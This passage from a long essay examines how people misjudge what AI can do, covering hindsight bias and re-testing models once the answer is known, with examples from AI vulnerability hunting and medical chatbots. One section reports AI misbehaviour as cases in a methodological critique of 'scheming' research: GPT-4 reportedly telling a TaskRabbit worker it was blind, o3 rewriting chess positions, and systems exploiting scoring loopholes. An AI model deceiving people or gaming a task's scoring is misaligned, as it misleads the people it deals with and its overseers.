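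Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed more directly that people judge AI by human standards of difficulty. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of 414 school mathematics problems right, while people got 67% right. It did no worse on the problems that people found hard, but participants expected it to. For every 10-point drop in people's success rate on a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about 3 points. They also reacted most strongly to the successes and failures that would reveal the most about a student's ability.

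Seeing a chatbot make strange mistakes can lead people to reject a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. Raters had found a large majority of Dewey's answers highly useful. Some of the mistakes were stranger than others. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a baby food. Both answers are useless, but only the first is a mistake a person might plausibly make. Participants who saw the stranger kind lowered their opinion of Dewey 80% more than the others did. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

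Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find the same reaction in their experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were in the simplest or the most complex diagrams changed bids by only one to two cents, which could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind strange errors if the pattern is easy to learn. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, which people don't get from a screenshot of one absurd error.

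People also carry their opinion of an AI system from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy was different on each task. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, their opinions moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted.

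In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical records of predictions and told them the source was an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. Past success raised participants' expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human.

Stories about AI plausibly affect beliefs the way stories about products and insurance policies do, but none of these experiments measured how a news story about an AI feat changes people's beliefs about what AI can do. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) comes closest. Participants saw messages about language models, based on messages in the media, then judged whether such models have each of 40 mental capacities. Describing the models as companions changed the answers. But believing that a chatbot has intentions is different from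 believing that it gets most diagnoses right.

### The apes that seemed to talk

Scientists, too, can infer a general ability from a striking instance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s came to believe that apes could learn human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko learned over 1,000 signs, and in 1978 her trainer, Francine Patterson, declared that language no longer belonged to humans alone.

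A child who invents the phrase "water bird" can almost certainly talk about many other things. It was natural to assume the same of Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed that phrase. But the researchers wrote down the combinations that impressed them, and nobody had worked out how often an ape that made many signs would produce a fitting pair by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to prove that apes could use language, and he recorded every interaction between his chimp, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim with the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange". Terrace concluded that Nim had learned to keep signing until a treat arrived. After Terrace published, funders abandoned the field. Their decision also rested heavily on one animal,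 although Terrace, unlike the enthusiasts, had counted everything it did.

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that research on AI "scheming" was repeating these mistakes. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the people in charge did not intend. One of the best-known examples comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a test that keeps bots off websites), and told the worker it was blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Without the full prompts, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone also hinted that the model should lie.

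Summerfield and colleagues also criticise studies that did count how often a behaviour occurred. One reported that AI models often cheat at chess. They accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, but the figure for another model, DeepSeek R1, was 8%. The study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, though these might just have been bad moves.

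Defenders of this research can reply that one case is enough to reveal a danger. Summerfield and colleagues answer that without repetition nobody can tell a tendency from a fluke, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. Both can be right, because a verified case is evidence that a model can deceive someone, but not of how often it would do so unprompted. Researchers who ran one deception experiment made the same distinction and called their single example an existence proof.

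A second reply is that scheming could be so harmful that people should act on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues object that the stakes should not affect how people judge the evidence. They are right, but the stakes can affect how much evidence someone needs before taking precautions, just as a person who thinks a fire is unlikely can still buy a smoke alarm. A third reply is that AI improves quickly while apes did not. Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison breaks down here and that it is sometimes right to publish early.

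*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for collecting anecdotes. It documents 26 instances of AI systems doing something their developers had not expected, such as exploiting a loophole in how a task was scored. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of bad behaviour, so it largely avoids the complaint that researchers coaxed the behaviour out of the model. It shows that such surprises occur in many kinds of AI system. Dharna and colleagues also call the tendency commonplace, but 26 cases chosen because they were surprising cannot show how common it is.

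### Why failure stories outlive the models that failed

People sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. It also cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. These experiments cannot show which error is more common among the public, because the researchers' choice of tasks determines which mistake participants can make. In one test, for example, Dreyfuss and Raux deliberately picked problems on which people were likely to trust AI too much.

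Failure stories go out of date more often than success stories, because later models can usually solve whatever earlier ones solved. A reader who never learned which version failed has no reason to connect the story with a particular month.

People who have dismissed a tool, like the mathematicians who had dismissed AI models, see little that could change their minds. Of the participants who saw Dewey's stranger mistakes, 1.3% went on to use the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the others. People who do try a newer model may still start from their opinion of the old one and revise it too slowly, as participants did in Biswas and colleagues' experiment.

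Even a correction may not completely remove the impression a story leaves. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) gave 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on imaginary companies, sometimes with a story. In some cases, participants then learned that the verdict was about a different company, so they should have returned to their original estimates. Their estimates stayed about 1 percentage point off after a verdict alone and 4.2 points off after a verdict with a story, and they were more confident in the estimates that followed a story. About a third of the stories' extra effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

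"That was last year's model" is a similar correction, since it leaves the story true but makes it irrelevant to the model in question. An error of a few points is small, though, and most people who remember an old failure are probably further off, because nobody has told them that the model has changed.

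## How knowing the outcome changes judgment

Participants in Musolff and colleagues' experiment did not fully return to their original estimates after learning that a story was irrelevant. People have similar trouble setting aside the outcome of an event. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reported the experiments that started research on hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of real but obscure events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence stating a different outcome as fact, so three of them read something false.

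| Outcome | Estimate by students who did not know the outcome | Estimate by students who read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered four events. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Reading the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 out of 7, while students who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

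People can be right to raise their estimate of how likely an event was after learning that it happened. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If the first four draws are two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue, it makes sense to conclude that the chance of drawing blue was a little above 50%. Similarly, when an AI model solves a problem, people have good reason to think the problem was easier for AI than they had supposed.

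The mistake is failing to notice that learning the outcome has changed one's opinion. Fischhoff asked students who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, and knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. When students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

### Misremembered predictions

Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of 15 possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, and then to say which events had happened. About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was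 67% when the sessions were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart, though the difference could just about be chance. Only 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened.

These errors made the past look less surprising than it had been. The students reported that 10% of the events they had given no chance of happening did happen. Yet they remembered seeing hardly any of the events that happened as unlikely.

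The same error could easily affect opinions about AI, though Fischhoff and Beyth did not ask about it. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will pass some test within a year, it passes, and they remember having said 50%. One such error does little harm, but someone who makes it about a dozen advances may never find out that they consistently expected too little. Fischhoff and Beyth also suggested that people may not notice when an event fails to happen, so enthusiasts who predicted an AI breakthrough that never came may never think about the prediction again.

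### "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen"

*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), divides the bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgment, as Nixon's observers did. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, and foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it. Roese and Vohs cite experiments in which the components varied separately, but call the evidence for this division sparse.

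An outcome seems inevitable in hindsight mainly because people have found an explanation for it. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when events make a better story. In one experiment, people who watched a computer animation of a road accident showed more than twice as much hindsight bias as people who received the same information in text and a diagram.

After the fact, people can explain both AI successes and AI failures in ways that make them seem predictable. Each step of a finished proof follows from the one before, so a reader can forget that nobody knew beforehand which steps to take. A chatbot's invented court case can also seem predictable to someone who knows that the program writes text one likely piece at a time. But that fact could just as easily have explained why a chatbot would never solve an open problem in mathematics, which a chatbot has done. An explanation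 that would fit any outcome gives no reason to think anyone could have predicted the actual one.

How foreseeable an event seems in hindsight depends partly on how easily an explanation comes to mind, since people mistake ease for certainty. It also depends on self-esteem. According to Roese and Vohs, people who had some control over a bad outcome tend to say they could not have seen it coming, while bystanders say they knew it would happen. If this holds for AI, a company whose chatbot gave dangerous advice will find the failure less foreseeable than its critics do, even if everyone is sincere. The company's record of warnings before the incident would be better evidence than either side's memory.

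### How strong the bias is

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average d of 0.39, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know an outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) analyzed 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a d of about 0.35. They called the effect small and estimated that the bias might change the decisions of anywhere from nobody to 7–27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

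Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. News about AI concerns real events that many people welcome or fear, so hindsight bias about it may be smaller than average.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found hindsight bias, with an effect size of d = 0.60. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, they also found the bias (d = 0.40) among 608 participants when they repeated a 1977 experiment on how people judge scientific results, which is closer to reading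 about an AI breakthrough.

The other two replications failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't (d = 0.12 across all comparisons). Pinto (2024) also looked at symptoms of depression and reported the result in nearly the same words, so the two papers may describe the same data. *Hindsight Bias Around the World*, an internet study of 225 people on four continents, found a large bias everywhere except among German and Dutch participants, who showed none. Hindsight bias is probably real, but we can't assume that it has affected a particular person's opinion.

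### Doctors who know the diagnosis

In 1981 the psychologist Hal Arkes and colleagues gave physicians a case history with four possible diagnoses. Physicians who were not told the correct diagnosis gave a 44% chance to Reiter's syndrome, a form of arthritis that follows an infection, and 29% to gout. Physicians who were told that one of these was correct showed no hindsight bias. But those who were told that one of the two less likely diagnoses was correct gave it two to three times the probability that the first group had.

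Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988) tested for hindsight bias among 160 physicians and trainees at hospital conferences where doctors discuss a difficult case before hearing the diagnosis. Some estimated the probabilities of the possible diagnoses before the announcement and others after it. Arkes put the difference at about 12 percentage points in a 2013 article quoted in Collins's *Hindsight*. Those who already knew the answer thought the case was easier than it was, and so believed they had little to learn from it. The most senior physicians did not show the bias on the hardest cases, because they recognised that the disease was too rare, or its symptoms too unusual, for them to have diagnosed it.

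A surprising outcome can increase hindsight bias or prevent it. Roese and Vohs write that surprise strengthens the bias only when people find an explanation that resolves it. A startling AI result may therefore soon seem obvious if it is easy to explain, but stay startling if nobody can explain it.

Outcomes also affect how people judge the quality of a decision, which psychologists call outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anaesthesiologists descriptions of 21 cases in which a patient had suffered harm. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Reviewers were about 30 percentage points less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent. The medical blog St Emlyn's, in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, describes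 a 2019 study in which clinicians sometimes judged identical care much more harshly if the patient had died. The clinicians' seniority made no difference, and the effect did not appear in a case of chest pain.

People may also judge a decision to use AI by its outcome. When a patient follows a chatbot's suggestion, asking the chatbot looks wise if the suggestion leads to a diagnosis and reckless if it is wrong, even though the patient knew the same amount in both cases.

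Experience reduces hindsight bias in some kinds of work. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which baseball players predicted where each simulated hit would land, saw the result, and then recalled their prediction. Experts showed less bias than novices. Roese and Vohs think expertise helps people who get frequent, clear feedback, such as weather forecasters, more than it helps political experts, who don't get such feedback. Someone who records an AI model's results on the same tasks every week is more like the forecaster, while a commentator who reads about a new feat every month is more like the political expert.

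### The curse of knowledge

Fischhoff's students overestimated how well uninformed people would have guessed. In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber called this problem the curse of knowledge. They showed some participants companies' actual earnings and asked them to predict the forecasts of people who had not seen the figures. Participants had a financial incentive to be accurate, but their predictions still leaned towards the actual earnings. Trading in an experimental market cut the error by about half.

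Hindsight bias concerns what people think they knew, or would have known, before an outcome. The curse of knowledge is broader, because it can involve anything one person knows and another doesn't. An engineer who works with chatbots every day may assume lawyers know that chatbots invent court cases, and so judge a lawyer who trusted one too harshly. An experienced user may likewise think anyone could have got a good answer from a model, even though getting it depended on knowing what to ask. Both examples are inferences from the earnings experiment, whose informed participants were in much the same position.

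### When solved problems stop counting as intelligence

People in AI have long complained that a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. They call this the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck wrote in her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this was not thinking.

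Hindsight bias is one possible explanation. Once people know that a machine succeeded and how, they may feel that the task was always mechanical. But they may also have learned something true. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it could only play chess. People could reasonably conclude that playing chess well does not require general intelligence. Claiming that everybody had always known this would be hindsight bias, since Hofstadter had guessed otherwise in print.

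When AI solves a mathematical problem, critics may say that it must have been easy. They may be partly right, because models tend to solve the easier problems first. But their opinion is weak evidence if they formed it after seeing the solution. A judgment made before the solution is much better evidence. Bloom's 68 conjectures have this advantage, because he chose them for their difficulty while they were still open.

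Fischhoff's design could show how much of the AI effect is hindsight. Researchers could describe a task to two groups, tell only one that a model had done it, and ask both how much intelligence the task requires. If the informed group gave lower ratings even when asked to ignore the result, hindsight would explain at least part of the effect. Telling a third group that the model had failed would test whether failures make AI's limits look obvious.

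### Which remedies work

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field, reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, though helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it.

The best-tested remedy for hindsight bias is to think about how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 experiment, Arkes and colleagues asked some clinicians to give a reason why each of several competing diagnoses might be correct. This reduced their bias but did not eliminate it. Roese and Vohs call the method consistently effective, whereas Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was, on average, as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in other studies. Both can be right if the average includes many remedies that fail.

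Thinking of alternative outcomes can also backfire. People who struggle to come up with ten may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was bound to happen, so Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three. A reader impressed by an AI success could name two ways the attempt might have failed. After an AI failure, the reader could ask what would have led to success, such as giving the model more information or using a newer version.

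The students in the Nixon study misremembered their estimates even though they had written them down. Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had made no predictions, and those students' reconstructions were biased to a similar degree. Going back to the written estimate helps, so a dated forecast is more useful than a memory of having been right.

It is less clear how much hindsight bias harms later judgments. Roese and Vohs argue that it makes people overconfident, and cite a study in which researchers induced hindsight bias about horse races and participants became more willing to place similar bets. But Silverstein (2025) says in a doctoral dissertation, *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, that researchers had long assumed this effect without showing it. The bias may even be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which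 people who misremembered their old estimates also made better estimates about new objects. Someone could therefore misremember what they thought of AI two years ago and still judge today's models accurately, though they would judge their own forecasting record poorly and probably be too hard on people who had failed to predict what happened.

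## Asking the model again once the answer is known

Someone who knows the answer to a problem can unintentionally pass that knowledge on to a model. After one model solves a hard problem, people often give the same problem to a cheaper model to see whether it could have done it too. Patients who finally have a diagnosis type their symptoms into a chatbot to see whether it would have found the diagnosis sooner. Both are making a hindsight-informed re-query, which means giving a model a solved problem in a form shaped by knowledge of the answer. The model often succeeds, and the asker concludes that it could have solved the original problem, but the version they gave it was usually easier.

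### What the asker supplies

Whoever first finds a security flaw in a large program has to decide which of thousands of files to read, but anyone who asks a model about the flaw later can paste in the relevant code. Suppose a model looks in the right place in one run out of 20, and recognises the flaw 90% of the time once it gets there. On its own it would find the flaw in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of runs, but a later test that gives it the relevant code would show a 90% success rate.

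By then, the person asking also knows which facts matter. A man with a rash, aching knees and constant tiredness might tell his doctor about a new job, an old mattress and a walking holiday. Once he knows he has Lyme disease, which ticks spread, he will tell the model about the holiday and leave out the mattress, and so do part of the diagnosis himself.

Someone who asks the model again after learning the answer also knows that there is something to find. A doctor has to work out which tired patients are ill, and a programmer checking code has to decide whether it has a flaw at all. A program that answered "flawed" every time would catch every known flaw, so a test made up only of cases with known flaws could not distinguish it from an expert.

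People who know the answer also know when to stop asking. If a chatbot gives the right diagnosis in 20% of its replies, someone who asks up to ten times and stops at the right one has an 89% chance of getting it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Someone who doesn't know the answer and asks ten times gets about eight wrong replies and has no way to tell which are right.

People rarely notice that they are giving this help, because the curse of knowledge makes the important facts seem obvious. If the model misses the answer even with help, it probably could not have solved the original problem when used in the same way, whereas a success doesn't show whether it could have. Critics can also bias a re-query towards failure by reusing wording that they know once caused a mistake, and repeating it until the model fails again.

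### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on the whole task, giving it a complete software project and a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Separate copies then each examined one file, ran the software to test their guesses, and reported any flaw they found. Finding the worst flaw in OpenBSD took a thousand such runs.

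Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing security flaws, tested other models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased and published the results. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight cheap models the code behind these flaws. The main one was in another operating system, FreeBSD. Fort's team gave the models only the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained the flaw and told them where its data came from. All eight detected the flaw. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model worked out the whole problem and another worked out part of it.

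Fort warned that the models had received the right function, often with hints, so the results were an upper bound on what they would achieve in an unaided search. Fort also wrote that Mythos was almost certainly an outstanding model, and disputed only how exclusive its abilities were. The Decoder reported the test under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which Fort's caveats did not support.

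Chase Brower, a user of the social network X, then gave the repaired FreeBSD function to the smallest of the eight models, which still reported a flaw. Fort called this a very fair test and ran both versions of the function through six models, three times each.

| Model | Flagged the flawed code | Flagged the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
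| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Three of the models flagged both the flawed and the unflawed code every time, so their alarms could not distinguish the two. Across all six models, sensitivity was 18/18 (100%) and specificity was 6/18 (33%), so the likelihood ratio of an alarm was 1 / (1 − 0.33) = 1.5.

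An alarm this weak is almost useless in a search. If one function in 1,000 is flawed, the odds against any given function being flawed are 999 to 1, and an alarm shortens them only to 666 to 1. In a program with 1,000 functions, the models would raise about 667 alarms, one of them real. These figures are only an illustration, because the false-alarm rate comes from a single function that until recently contained a flaw, and more ordinary code might cause fewer alarms. Fort also thought the prompt had nudged the models towards finding something.

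GPT-OSS-120b got all six runs right, but three runs on repaired code without a false alarm are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A model that raised false alarms 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of raising none in three runs.

Two other security companies gave the models less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model tried eight times per flaw. Only 3 of the 80 runs named the right function as their main finding, and none described the flaw completely. When Semgrep supplied just the FreeBSD function, the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recognised the nature of the problem in all 24 of their runs. Knowing which function to read therefore helped a great deal, and even the harder test had told the models which file to read.

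Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* also started from the right file, but had the model divide it into chunks and a separate agent inspect each one. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 never found it, though both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, and the flaw was in the thirtieth. Vidoc did not publish a false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how many of the other 41 also produced a warning.

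### A search without directions

AISLE's next test dealt with much of the criticism. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that reads whole files. A cheap model writes a short security briefing about a file, a second request looks for flaws, and several rounds of sceptical review discard weak findings. Fort ran the scanner with six models, three times each, on the FreeBSD file before and after the repair. It detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original file and raised a false alarm in 1 of 18 on the repaired one. The detection rate was lower than in the first test, but an alarm now had a likelihood ratio of 13.

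The false-alarm count seems to include only reports of the flaw that FreeBSD's developers had just repaired. A warning about another, nonexistent problem in the file would not have counted, though a reviewer would have spent just as much time on it. The likelihood ratio of 13 therefore measures how well the scanner noticed one repair.

Fort then ran the scanner on the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, without telling it where to look. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. The team examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, using coding assistants to help, and reported several to FreeBSD's developers. Fort's heading lists two confirmed bugs, but the text beneath it mentions the maintainer's confirmation only for the first. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating another flaw, which had been in the code for about 26 years. The weekend's work, including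 a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model use.

That scan showed that a small, cheap model inside a simple scaffold can find a real, unknown flaw in a major operating system without being pointed to it. AISLE's more elaborate commercial system later found three more FreeBSD flaws, which developers have since patched, according to AISLE's announcement. People who dismissed the company's first test because it used isolated code would have been wrong to conclude that small models could not do the search.

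The scan did not establish the rate, because Fort did not say how many of the reviewed candidates were real, and nobody reviewed the rest of the hundreds of candidates. Fort also tried the scanner on flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reliably detected only a handful, and the results table shows the one it detected most reliably. Fort did not report that the scanner had found the OpenBSD flaw. None of these repeat queries tested whether a model could write a working attack, which Mythos Preview had done far better than its predecessor.

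Anthropic's record also has gaps. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 projects. Outside firms checked 1,900 of them and judged 1,726, or 90.8%, to be real. Anthropic had said that it sent the most severe findings to human reviewers, so the 1,900 may not be typical of the rest. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many false alarms the model raised before filtering.

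Every company in this dispute reached a conclusion that suits what it sells. Anthropic sells access to models, and it presented the model as the breakthrough. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc sell security tools, and all three argued that the software around the model matters most. In a post on its site, AISLE matching Mythos on FreeBSD flaws, AISLE noted that it would be ahead by three to two if Anthropic's main flaw were left out. These interests are a reason to look for the missing numbers, but they don't make the published ones false. Fort published the transcripts and the 12 false alarms that hurt AISLE's case.

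### A year of work in an hour

On 3 January 2026, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, wrote on X about a different kind of re-query. Her team had been trying since the previous year to build software that coordinates several AI agents. In the post, which Willison (2026) quotes, she said that she had described the problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that "it generated what we built last year in an hour." PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the post drew 5.4 million views within hours.

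Dogan had mentioned in her post that there were various options and that not everyone agreed on them. The next day she gave more detail, which The Decoder added to its story, *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026). She wrote that Google had built several versions over the year without a clear winner, and that a coding agent given the best surviving ideas could produce a decent toy version in about an hour. The version she had built was a useful starting point but was not fit for real use.

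Her accounts of the prompt are hard to reconcile. The prompt was three paragraphs long, contained no confidential details and, by one account, drew on the ideas that had survived. Yet she told readers that the agent had reached the right design without instructions. If so, the agent did more than type out a plan she had given it. Outsiders would need to see the three paragraphs to judge how much of the design was already in them.

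Even if the prompt gave nothing away, Dogan knew what a good answer looked like. She told readers that the previous 12 months had gone into validating different options, and that by the end she knew the ideal pattern. A year earlier, the same output would have been one more proposal for her colleagues to argue about. Another engineer, Gene Sobolev, similarly said that he had rebuilt a project in a couple of hours, but only because he had already spent three years on it.

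Some readers took Dogan's post to mean that the agent had replaced a team's year of work, while others could dismiss it because of the word "toy". Building a working prototype of a complicated system from three paragraphs would have seemed out of reach a few years earlier, and Dogan herself had thought in 2023 that such tools were five years away. But her post could not show how the agent would have done at the start of the project, when nobody knew which design to prefer.

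### Patients who already know the diagnosis

A patient who tests a chatbot after a diagnosis has usually heard a doctor retell the illness in the right order, pick out the symptoms that mattered and give them medical names. Before the diagnosis, the same patient might have written something like the opening message in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026): "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning." The imaginary sender was a diabetic who had skipped insulin and was in danger of a life-threatening complication.

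Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between such a message and a clear medical question. Turning one into the other is a large part of a doctor's work. They cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

They tested three models on four invented patients, each of whom began with a vague message. In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In other runs, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when the model asked for them. In just one of six runs, the diabetes came up before the patient volunteered a clue. All the models recognised the danger once they were told about the skipped insulin. A person who typed "diabetic, vomiting, missed insulin" after leaving hospital would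 therefore get a good answer, and could wrongly believe that the chatbot would have caught the problem the night before.

The models asked better questions in the case of a sore calf, and in all six conversations they learned about the long car ride that pointed to a blood clot. The four cases can't be used to estimate how often chatbots miss such facts, because there are too few of them and the researchers chose them to demonstrate the problem.

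Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the gap with real people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios based on conditions they had in mind, and revised the text until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, all included the intended condition in their lists of possibilities. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, but they were clear to a trained reader, as a patient's account often is after diagnosis.

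The researchers gave the scenarios directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They also randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of these models, or any other source they liked, to work out what was wrong and what to do. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group, who mostly used search engines or trusted websites, did better than the people using the models at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing care.

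In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information, although they had the full scenario in front of them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the whole text. Many users then failed to pick it out. The models had offered about two possibilities per conversation, only a third of them right, and the users had no way of knowing which. Someone who already knew the answer would avoid both problems, because they would include the facts that matter and recognise the right suggestion.

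Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the 34.5% is not a measure of the chatbots available in late 2026. Their participants were also imagining an illness, which may make people less careful about what they report. In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues went beyond their evidence when they wrote that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". The trial showed that people did badly with three models of that period, but the same models did very well when somebody else had organised the case.

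Later work suggests that a chatbot can close much of the gap by asking questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for Google in which 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app each described their own symptoms to one of five versions of an AI system. Four versions interviewed the user before suggesting possible diagnoses, and the fifth let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate. In roughly three-quarters of cases, their first five suggestions included the diagnosis the user later reported receiving from a clinician.

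Hindsight may have helped here too. Breda and colleagues asked users to report a diagnosis either at the time of the conversation or two weeks later, so some already had one when they described their symptoms. The researchers acknowledge that people with long-standing illnesses may have known which details to mention. Comparing users diagnosed before the conversation with those diagnosed afterwards would show how much this mattered.

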